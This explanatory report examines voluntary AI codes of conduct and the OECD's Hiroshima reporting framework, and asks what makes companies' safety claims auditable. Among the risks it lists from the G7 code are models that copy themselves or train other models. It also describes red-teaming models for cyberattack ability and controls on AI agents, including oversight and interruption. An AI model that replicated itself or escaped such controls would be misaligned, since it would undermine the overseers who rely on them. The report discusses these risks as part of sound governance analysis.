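# How voluntary AI codes of conduct turn principles into auditable reporting categories

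## What voluntary AI codes are and where they came from

A voluntary AI code of conduct is a list of actions that organisations developing or using advanced artificial intelligence can choose to commit to. Governments, international bodies and companies have produced several since 2023, when ChatGPT and similar systems were already widely used and most countries had no law aimed at them. The codes contain similar commitments to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, tell users what it cannot do, and deal with incidents afterwards. In February 2025 the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies) introduced a questionnaire that organisations can use to describe publicly what they do under one of these codes.

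### Principles, codes, standards, reporting frameworks and laws

These terms mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably, and the differences determine how much an outsider can check. Transparency is a convenient topic for comparing them.

A principle is a broad statement of what AI developers should aim for, with no test for whether anyone has met it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles. Under the one on transparency, those who build or operate AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" and consistent with what is technically possible at the time.

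A code of conduct turns aims into actions. Action 3 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code) is to report publicly on a system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. This includes publishing a transparency report for every significant new release. The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies, and the European Union also takes part.

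A technical standard sets detailed requirements for how to do a job. Experts at a standards body agree on these requirements so that different organisations work the same way and an auditor can certify the result. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including the records it keeps.

A reporting framework is a fixed set of questions or fields that organisations use to describe how they carry out the actions in a code. It adds no new actions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code.

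A law applies whether or not anyone has signed it, and the state can punish those who break it. For example, *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request.

A document's title does not reliably show what kind of document it is. Two of the texts below are called "commitments", but they belong with the codes because they list actions that companies chose to adopt.

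### From the OECD principles to the EU code

The OECD's governing council adopted its Recommendation on 22 May 2019, after an expert group of more than 50 people had worked on the ideas. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it the following month. The council revised the text in 2023 and again in 2024, partly to cover generative AI. Endorsing the principles creates no legal obligation. By the time of the second revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

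The first of the codes dates from July 2023, when seven companies made a set of promises to the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, including internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to GPT-4 or Claude 2.

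Canada followed within weeks, launching its code on 27 September (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI*, 2023). The Canadian code has six outcomes, such as safety and accountability, and 18 measures under them. A table assigns each measure to developers, to "managers" (those who put a system into operation and monitor it), or to both, with extra measures for systems open to the public. For example, the measure calling for a third-party audit before release applies only to developers of public systems. The autumn 2023 version of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) listed 14 organisations; the current page lists 46 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023).

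Both governments presented their codes as stopgaps. The American companies intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* described the Canadian code as a bridge to rules under a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died when Parliament closed ahead of the 2025 election, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. The voluntary code remains in place for now, but the current version no longer includes the 2023 wording that it applied "in advance of binding regulation."

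The G7 had meanwhile opened its own talks at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* is dated 30 October 2023. The code has 11 actions, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* also lists 11 guiding principles for the same developers. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, G7 digital ministers endorsed the wider package on 1 December. The G7 governments also promised in the code to develop monitoring tools to help organisations stay accountable. They began this work in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 with the OECD's support, and it led to the reporting framework.

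These documents borrow heavily from one another. The White House text and the Hiroshima code both list hacking ability as a risk to test for, with the same caveat that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". A Canadian measure on making sure "staff are familiar with their duties" appears unchanged in action 5 of the Hiroshima code. The G7 did add items that the White House list lacked, notably the disclosure of risk management policies, work on technical standards, and protections for personal data and intellectual property. Still, a company that has signed three codes has largely made the same promises three times, so counting signatures overstates how much companies have committed to.

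On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) restates all eight White House commitments, in order, as existing best practice. It then commits each company to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it will keep its models below that point, and in the extreme not develop or deploy a model at all. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning its own policy on identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025. A closing note reads: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." None of the earlier codes had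 a similar provision, although each company still sets the thresholds it will be judged against. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025.

The EU code came last and is based on a law, the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice over three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants, the European Commission reports. It appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the Act's duties on model providers began to apply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and lists 21 companies that have signed all of them.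 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which joined both the White House and the Seoul commitments, is not on the list.

### Three senses of "voluntary"

All of these codes are voluntary, but they differ in how much freedom they give organizations to stay out, to choose how to comply, and to fail to comply without a penalty.

Signing any of these codes is voluntary, but the consequences of not signing differ. A developer that ignores the Hiroshima code perhaps loses some goodwill. A model provider that ignores the EU code still has all its duties under the AI Act and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The European Commission (2025) expects such a provider to explain how it complies, for instance through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with those in the code, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.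 A company that declines the EU code may therefore well be measured against it anyway. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and are then in the same position as providers that never signed. In 2026 the Commission used the same approach for a code on labelling AI-generated content, which deployers as well as providers can sign.

The Hiroshima code leaves organisations a great deal of freedom in how they comply. They follow it in proportion to the risks, and many of the actions are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where feasible". Its wording is also softer than that of the earlier White House text, in which companies commit to establishing bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws in their systems, or to adding AI to their existing bounty schemes. In the Hiroshima code, organisations "are encouraged to consider" such things. The Seoul signatories must have thresholds, but may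 define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. Canada's code gives organisations less freedom over who does what, because this is set out in the table, but more freedom to decide how much is enough.

Under the EU arrangement, providers have fixed duties but can choose how to show that they meet them. They may rely on the code, on a European harmonised standard once one exists, or on some other adequate means. Compliance with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties the standard covers, whereas adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

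The EU code differs most sharply from the others in its link to legal penalties. The White House, Canadian, Hiroshima and Seoul texts contain no sanctions for signatories that break their commitments. The EU code contains none either and creates no obligations of its own, but the Act behind it provides for fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it takes commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. One ground for a fine is giving the regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Hiroshima code has no equivalent penalty, which is a significant gap because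 its system relies on companies describing their own practices.

### Who writes, runs and reads the codes

| Code | Who wrote or issued it | Who runs it | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | The White House, for seven companies | No standing body | The public; other companies and governments, through information sharing |
| Canada's code (2023) | The federal industry department, after hearing from 92 respondents | The same department, which lists signatories | Consumers and outside experts |
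| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 governments | The OECD, which receives and publishes reports | Anyone; no single intended reader |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The British and South Korean governments, for 16 companies | Each company, through its own safety framework | The public; home governments for sensitive detail |
| EU code (2025) | Thirteen independent experts | The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI models | The AI Office; companies that build on the models |

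The last column is a weak point for the Hiroshima code. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 reports, conducted interviews and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. They found uncertainty about whom the reports were for. Business customers comparing AI products, researchers, policymakers and rival companies could all use them, but these readers want different things and none of them has the AI Office's power to demand a better answer.

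The organisations that write the reports also vary. A model developer trains the underlying model. An application developer builds a product on a model that someone else trained, and a deployer uses an AI system or offers it to others without having built the model. One company may do all three, but the roles often fall to separate firms. For example, a laboratory trains a language model, a software company turns it into a tool for handling insurance claims, and an insurer runs the tool. The laboratory can test whether the model helps with weapons design, but only the insurer will notice that the tool rejects valid claims. The Canadian officials describe a similar case, in which a system's manager sees the system giving inaccurate health advice. The manager adjusts its own safeguards if it can, and otherwise reports the problem to the developer, who logs it and updates the system.

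The Hiroshima code is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the reporting framework is also open to deployers and covers a much wider range of systems. Bogen and colleagues give the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is very nearly the OECD's definition of *any* AI system, and it would include a spam filter. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, limited their commitments to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, and the AI Act currently presumes that a model belongs in its top category once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The OECD framework's broad scope has brought in a wide range of participants, including three firms with fewer than ten employees among the first 24. It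 also means that two reports under the same heading may describe quite different activities.

Forty-seven jurisdictions could endorse the OECD principles because the text is so broad that almost any conduct is compatible with some reading of it. Companies can endorse them for the same reason. A developer that publishes its full test results and one that publishes a page of marketing can both sincerely say that they provide meaningful information appropriate to the context, so their endorsements don't show which of them has kept the principle. To find out, a reader needs a statement of what a particular organisation did that is specific enough to be false, and a way to check it.

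## From principle to question: how the Hiroshima reporting framework was built

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is meant to get such statements from organisations, but it provides no way to check them. The OECD turned the principles and the code's actions into a form by sorting the actions into themes and writing questions for organisations to answer on each theme. Each step changes the original meaning, sometimes substantially.

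### Drafting the questions, 2024 to 2026

After the Trento meeting, the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to develop the promised monitoring tools, and G7 leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit in June 2024. A task force of 17 organisations, which the OECD lists in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, informed the draft. Fourteen were companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others were a German AI research centre, France's national testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The firms with the most to report therefore helped decide the questions. This probably made the questions easier to answer, but any members who wanted more awkward ones were heavily outnumbered. Helping with the draft did not commit a company to using it. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of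 Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations preparing to report, lists the 25 that had reported by 1 May 2026, and Meta is not among them.

The OECD tested the draft from July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations in 10 countries. The participants included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, academic bodies and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). None came from France or Italy, although both are G7 members.

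The participants liked the draft's breadth and its closeness to the code, but many found it laborious. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) reports that 14 of the 20 wanted repetitive questions merged. Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points or links, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples. Nine wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Six asked for closer alignment with other voluntary schemes, such as the Seoul and White House commitments, to make the form easier to fill in. Four worried about having to disclose confidential information.

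The OECD launched version 1 on 7 February 2025 and invited the first reports by 15 April, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025). The questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions. Thirty-eight take free text, and one is a yes-or-no question on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks. The total is a little misleading because question 1.e puts three questions in one box, on evaluation metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who disclose flaws. A respondent can write at length about one and skip the other two without leaving a visible gap. Version 1 only partly reflects the pilot. It does not define the terms that nine participants had queried, and it still has two questions about using technical standards and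 two about sharing information on incidents.

The open text boxes produced very uneven answers. Hersey's *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025) attributes this partly to the unstructured form. The OECD prepared a replacement with help from an informal task force, and Microsoft again contributed, according to IT Brief UK. In March 2026 the OECD was inviting organisations to pilot version 2.0 (*Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026). Organisations from seven countries took part, and the OECD launched the new version in Paris on 28 May.

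Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) described version 1 as "aimed specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". According to OECD (2026), version 2.0 is meant to bring in many more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by its launch, including OpenAI and Microsoft but also the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea.

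### From eleven actions to seven themes

Version 1 and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* have the same seven themes. Each theme's heading lists the numbers of the actions it covers. The table shows which themes cover each action, and its last two rows give the number of questions under each theme.

| Action in the code | 1. Risk identification | 2. Risk management and security | 3. Transparency reporting | 4. Governance and incidents | 5. Content provenance | 6. Safety research | 7. Human and global interests |
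|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks | ● | ● | | | | ● | |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after release | | ● | | ● | | | |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limits | | | ● | | | | |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| 5. Adopt and disclose governance policies | | | ● | ● | | | |
| 6. Invest in security | ● | ● | | | | | |
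| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | | | | | ● | ● | |
| 8. Prioritise research on reducing risks | | | | | | ● | |
| 9. Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | | | | | | | ● |
| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| *Questions in version 1* | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| *Numbered questions in version 2.0* | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

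Only actions 3, 8 and 9 each fall under a single theme. Action 10, on technical standards, comes up under five themes, and action 4, on sharing information, under four. Arranging the form by theme is convenient for a large company filling it in, since its security staff can take one theme and its researchers another, but less convenient for someone using the report to check a company against the code. The OECD matches actions to whole themes rather than individual questions, so a reader interested in action 4 has to search four themes and decide which answers are relevant.

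The matching of actions to themes is also rather loose. The question about rewarding people who report flaws comes from action 2, but it appears under the first theme, whose heading omits that action. The Japanese guide reproduces a table from the OECD's own 2025 analysis of the reports, which leaves action 11 out of the transparency theme and action 7 out of the research theme. A company can write a good report without noticing these inconsistencies, but readers can't treat the finished report as an assessment of each action in turn.

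### Action 1 at every stage

The first action is about finding and reducing risks. It is based on the OECD principle that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle and should not pose unreasonable safety risks. The National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023) shows that action 1 opens with the same words as the G7's first guiding principle, and the code adds detail beneath them.

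Organisations that follow action 1 take measures to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". The G7 then describes how. They should use both internal and independent external testing, in secure environments and at several points, particularly before release. They should also try to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable. And they commit to consider seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

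- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- harm to health and safety, for example through control of physical systems
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to society and individuals, such as bias and discrimination
- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community

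This is the most specific text in the chain. An outsider with access to a developer's records could check whether the developer had tested a model's ability to help with weapons before releasing it. The purpose of the testing is much vaguer. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", a phrase that echoes the OECD principle and that the code does not define.

The questionnaire groups the code's actions into themes and splits the action on risk across three of them. Identifying risks falls under the first theme, managing them under the second, and funding research on them under the sixth. The code deals with risks, tests and remedies together, but in the questionnaire an organisation describes its tests in one place and its remedies in another. In version 1, only question 2.b, on how testing informs action, directly connects the two.

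The first question in version 1 is how the organisation defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". The form leaves out the code's references to weapons, hacking and self-copying models, so a developer that never considers them can still answer in full. Under the code, testing "should take place in secure environments", but in version 1 the organisation explains when it does this, "if at all", so "never" would be a complete answer. Unlike the code, though, version 1 has a company set out its own way of sorting risks, which may reveal more about its thinking than a promise to consider the seven risks the G7 lists.

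In version 2.0, the same question comes with a checklist on which organisations tick whether they keep an internal classification, tie extra safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability, follow outside frameworks or consult outside experts. Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy now appear only as examples in the option about thresholds, and self-copying models are no longer mentioned. A tick does not show which of the examples a company has in mind.

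In a free-text follow-up, 1A, the OECD asks organisations about "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". The wording is close to that of the Seoul commitments, and the question is more demanding than anything in version 1, although organisations without formal thresholds may describe their policies instead. Participants in the 2024 pilot had wanted to know what "unreasonable" meant. Two years later, the OECD left each organisation to define the word, which comes from a principle that governments endorsed.

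Microsoft filled in the version 1 box at some length. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes three "tracked high-risk capabilities" of its most capable models: significant help with weapons of mass destruction, significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft may deploy models that pose a low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards. Models that pose a high or critical risk need further review and mitigation first, and Microsoft undertakes to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently. Two of the code's seven kinds of risk thus reappear in this answer, and arguably a third, since a model that can do AI research might well train other models. The answer also attaches consequences to these risks, which the code did not. But it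 does not use the word "unreasonable" or explain how Microsoft tells a medium risk from a high one. For further detail, it refers to Microsoft's separate Frontier Governance Framework.

Anthropic answered the same question with one sentence that sends readers to a section of its online Transparency Hub. Most of the other answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) work the same way. The rules allowed this, because the OECD required an answer to every question and checked that links worked, but did not assess the substance. The hub may well hold more information than a text box would, but Anthropic can edit it at any time, so readers cannot tell from the report alone what the company was claiming in April 2025.

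*Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, makes the broader criticism, which also applies to version 2.0, that a company could complete the form without naming any risk it faces or explaining which mitigation addresses which risk. The form's requirements do allow this. Follow-up 1A invites examples of situations in which a model could pose an unreasonable risk, but they are optional, and the practices that organisations tick elsewhere are not linked to particular risks. Action 1 connects risks to mitigations, but a company's answers will do so only if the company chooses to include that connection.

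### What changed in version 2.0

Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions and 43 lettered follow-ups. Two of the numbered questions only introduce their follow-ups, which leaves 72 items to answer. Of these, 43 are tick-box or yes/no questions and 29 are free-text questions. Many come in pairs, with a yes/no question followed by a request for a description if the answer is yes. The form has more items than version 1 however they are counted, but a small firm can get through much of it quickly.

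In practice, the new version only lightly separates the three roles the OECD says it distinguishes: model developers, application developers and deployers. Respondents tick one or more roles at the start, and each question is labelled with the roles it suits. Twenty-one questions suit all three. Eight are for both kinds of developer, one (on the sources of training data) is for model developers alone, and one (on telling users that they are dealing with AI) is for application developers and deployers. A developer of either kind thus has 30 recommended questions and a deployer has 22.

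The labels are only recommendations, and each question is worded the same way for everyone. An insurer that runs a claims tool and the laboratory that trained the underlying model both have to explain how they classify risk. Some of the lists allow for the difference between them. Under cybersecurity, for example, an organisation can tick a box to show that its contracts leave the work to a model or infrastructure provider. Version 1 gave deployers no standard way to report whether another organisation was doing the work they did not do themselves.

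The questions on AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and act with some autonomy, often by using other software, are new. Version 1 did not mention them, and the 2023 code came no closer than a reference to "tool use" among its risks to health and safety. Question 14 establishes whether the organisation develops or deploys agents. Those that do then tick the controls they apply:

- limits on what an agent may do
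- human oversight or a means of interrupting it
- monitoring
- a log of its actions

Unusually, this list has a box for "Not currently implemented", so a company can admit that it lacks a control instead of leaving a blank. Other questions also cover agents, with boxes for assessing the risks when several agents interact, for emergency controls such as withdrawing an agent's permissions, and for telling users when a system is making purchases or sending messages on their behalf.

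Version 2.0 also draws on the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of pledges made after the Hiroshima code. They are the source of a box on testing models in under-represented languages and a question about publishing statistics on AI use. Companies can now use the framework to report on several voluntary schemes at once, which is roughly what six pilot participants wanted in 2024. This also means a company can answer some of the questions fully without having done anything the Hiroshima code calls for.

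The words "bias" and "disinformation" also no longer appear in version 2.0. Action 1 mentions "harmful bias" and "disinformation", and version 1 had questions about both. The nearest equivalents in version 2.0 include "differential outcomes across user groups" and "information integrity". Likewise, a question about research to minimise socio-economic and environmental *risks* is now about research on socio-economic and environmental *considerations*. The newer terms are easier for everyone to accept, but a reader learns less from a company's claim to have addressed them.

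The revision made some questions much sharper. In follow-up 2.A, an organisation describes how it decides to deploy a model or system, including who has the authority, what evidence and approvals they need, and which safeguards must be in place first. The code has no equally specific provision on release decisions. The closest questions in version 1 were about how the organisation tested whether a system was ready to leave development and how it used the results in responding to risks. A company could answer those by describing its testing methods without saying who had the authority to stop a release.

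### Listing practices instead of asking about them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) broke down its aims differently. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions. An organisation assigns responsibilities (govern), works out what its system is for and what could go wrong (map), assesses those risks (measure), and decides what to do about them (manage). NIST divides these functions into 72 subcategories of practice. Under one subcategory of the measure function, for instance, an organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents any risks it will not or cannot measure.

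Each NIST subcategory is a statement that is true or false of a given organisation, at least roughly. The Hiroshima framework uses questions, so only the answers can be true or false, and respondents decide how definite to make them. The NIST functions also build on one another, since an organisation should go on to measure and manage the risks it maps. This keeps risks linked to their remedies, which the Hiroshima themes tend to separate.

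The NIST framework is also voluntary, and an organisation can use all of it or a small part without publishing anything. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so it does not define an "unreasonable" risk either. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire lists the NIST framework as a tick-box under two separate questions on standards, but a tick does not show which of the 72 subcategories the organisation follows. *Unmitigated?* argues for combining the strengths of the two approaches. Under its proposal, companies would report publicly against a specified list of controls and state the risks each control addresses, so readers could compare the results across companies and over time.

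Open questions suit a school as well as a large laboratory, and they can bring out practices that the form's drafters had not thought of. In its 2025 report, Microsoft described an automated testing system in which one AI model plays a hostile user, another judges the resulting conversations, and staff compare those judgements with human ones. No box in version 2.0 describes this arrangement. Open questions also give respondents fewer hints. A company that mentions independent testing unprompted shows at least that it thinks the subject matters, whereas a list suggests the idea to every respondent.

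Omissions in free-text answers are hard to interpret. If a company doesn't mention independent testing, it may do none, or the writer may have run out of time. A list removes much of this doubt. Question 2 of version 2.0 has boxes for 17 ways of identifying and evaluating risks, and anyone can see which ones a company left empty. A small firm that has never written a risk policy can also use the list as a guide to what other organisations do. But a tick doesn't show how much work a company did. A company that spent an afternoon attacking its own model and one that spent three months can both tick "internal red teaming". Lists also go out of date quickly, as the hurried addition of AI agents to version 2.0 suggests.

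The designer of a form that lists practices must also decide which ones to include, and companies that helped to shape the form have an interest in the outcome. Version 2.0 lists safeguards for the lawful use of training data. Some are substantial, such as respecting machine-readable requests not to train on a website's content. Another is to carry out "data cleaning, qualification, and/or tokenization activities" as part of a "transformative" process. "Transformative" is a term in American copyright law that developers rely on to defend training on other people's work. Tokenisation, which means cutting text into pieces that a model can process, is a routine step in training a language model, so a developer could tick that box without doing anything to protect copyright holders.

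## What makes a reporting category auditable

A statement is auditable if an outsider with access to the evidence, and enough knowledge of AI to understand it, could decide whether the statement is true. The developer can show the outsider the evidence in confidence and need not publish it. But the evidence must still exist, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly and then deleted the results can no longer make an auditable statement about the test.

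A reporting category is auditable if an organisation cannot answer it fully without making statements that evidence could contradict. Most of version 1 of the Hiroshima questionnaire fails this test because a general description counts as a full answer. Follow-up 2.A in version 2.0 comes closer, because an organisation that names who can approve a release makes a statement that its own approval records could contradict.

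### The tests that accountants use

Accountants faced this problem long before AI developers did. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. An independent practitioner examines something that another party is responsible for, such as a company's emissions figures, and gives readers a conclusion about it. To do this, the practitioner needs criteria, which are stated tests for judging the subject. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains the five characteristics that make criteria suitable. The examples in the last column are invented.

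| Characteristic | What it requires | An AI criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusions help the intended readers make decisions | Hours spent on testing, for a customer who wants to know whether the model leaks personal data |
| Completeness | The criteria omit no factor that could affect the conclusions | A limit on hacking ability that ignores the software tools the model will have after release |
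| Reliability | Similarly qualified practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "Tested as appropriate" |
| Neutrality | The conclusions are free from bias | A pass mark that the developer picks after seeing the score |
| Understandability | The conclusions are clear to readers | A score on an in-house test that the developer does not describe |

The Hiroshima code often uses the qualifier "as appropriate", which is mainly a problem for reliability. One auditor might consider a week of testing appropriate while another might want three months, and the code provides no basis for deciding between them.

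An auditor has to decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the job. According to Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a guide for auditors, criteria from an established source are presumed suitable, but those that an organisation wrote for itself are not. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, and organisations that report under the Hiroshima framework decide for themselves what an "unreasonable" risk is. An auditor would therefore have to assess these thresholds and definitions before using them to audit the company. Ciferi adds that completeness is the characteristic people most often miss, since criteria can look well defined and still leave out something material.

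A checkable statement has six parts: subject, practice, criterion, date, responsible person and evidence. The subject is the model, identified by version because developers often change a model after testing it. The practice is what the company did to the model. The date lets an auditor find the right records and check whether the test came before the release. She can question the responsible person, identified by name or post, and check the answers against the evidence. Some parts matter more than others. An auditor with full access could probably work out who ran a test if the report left out the name, but without a criterion she could establish only what happened, not whether it was good enough.

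### One claim in four versions

Suppose an imaginary developer is reporting on how it red-teams its models. It begins with a sentence that would fit comfortably into most of the codes:

> We red-team our models as appropriate.

An auditor could decide almost nothing about this. If she found no records of any testing, the developer could reply that testing had not been appropriate. The developer tries again:

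> We red-team every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before we release it.

This version could be false. The auditor could compare the list of releases with the test records, and a single untested release would refute it. But one employee's idle afternoon would count as red-teaming, and the auditor would have to guess whether an updated version of an old model is "new". A third attempt deals with one particular test:

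> Between 2 and 20 March 2026, six members of our security team and four testers from an outside firm tried to make Model M, version 3.1, write working attacks on 50 known software flaws.

Now the auditor could look at the contract with the outside firm, the testers' timesheets and the logs, and decide whether the test took place as described. She still could not say whether the model passed. A model that wrote 50 working attacks would fit the sentence as well as one that wrote none. In its last version the developer keeps that sentence and adds three more:

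> Under a rule we adopted on 15 January 2026, we release a model only if it succeeds on no more than two of the 50 flaws. Version 3.1 succeeded on one. Our head of security approved its release on 27 March, and we keep the transcripts and scores for five years.

With this information, the auditor could count the successes again, check that the rule was set before the test, and confirm that customers received version 3.1 rather than a later one. She could then determine whether the developer had kept to its rule, but not whether the model is safe. The limit of two successes in 50 may be unwise, and known flaws may be a poor guide to unknown ones, but the developer has stated its criterion clearly enough for people to raise these objections.

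If the transcripts showed four successes, the last version would be false but just as auditable. It would also be more useful than the first version, which is hard to call false.

Auditability is also different from transparency. The developer could make its last version auditable without making it public by sending it to a regulator in confidence. It is more common for a report to be public but not auditable. The first 24 Hiroshima reports are all public and run from 9 to 60 pages, but Bogen and colleagues found that most responses, even the relatively detailed ones, were high-level and difficult to verify.

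A statement can look specific without being auditable. "Model M is 40 per cent safer than its predecessor" contains a precise number, but no one can check it without knowing how the developer measured safety.

### How the question shapes the answer

The Hiroshima reports were vague partly because of the form. Bogen and colleagues observe that many of its questions were versions of "Does your organization do X?", and that companies gave similarly general answers. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to report that they had policies and practices but gave little detail on what these involved, such as how they obscured personal details in training data or stopped a model from revealing what it had learned from users' prompts. The answers on accountability and risk were even vaguer, with little about how companies assign responsibility or what they do to reduce a risk.

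Most of the organisations also did not distinguish current practices from those they were piloting or planning, which they could have done by adding dates. They described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. The typical answer roughly matched the second version in the example above.

The wording of the questions may not fully explain the missing detail. Every respondent had the same form, so readers cannot tell from the reports alone how much is missing because of the questions and how much because companies were reluctant to reveal it. Bogen and colleagues themselves attribute some of the missing detail to respondents' choices. Still, a yes-or-no question makes it easy to withhold detail, because a short general answer is complete.

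The researchers propose adding sub-questions where a question seems to invite vague responses. On risk, they would ask whether a report explains how the organisation ranks its risks, instead of merely claiming to have a method. They would also ask who makes decisions in high-risk situations, how staff escalate a problem, at what stages the organisation identifies and approves risks, and how independent the safety teams are from the product teams. The answers would show what the organisation does in practice and who is responsible. None of these questions sets a pass mark or requires a result, though the researchers recommend elsewhere adding quantitative measurements. They also warn that asking for too much detail could put off smaller companies, which is a real drawback in a voluntary scheme.

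### Incidents: definitions, fields and deadlines

Incident reporting ought to be the easiest category to make auditable, because an incident involves a particular system at a particular time, and often someone outside the company has records of it too. Under the Hiroshima framework, organisations describe their general approach to handling incidents. Two other schemes cover individual incidents: the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, which anyone can use, and the EU code, which covers the developers of the most powerful models.

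The OECD's terms come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). As Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, restate them, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
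- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

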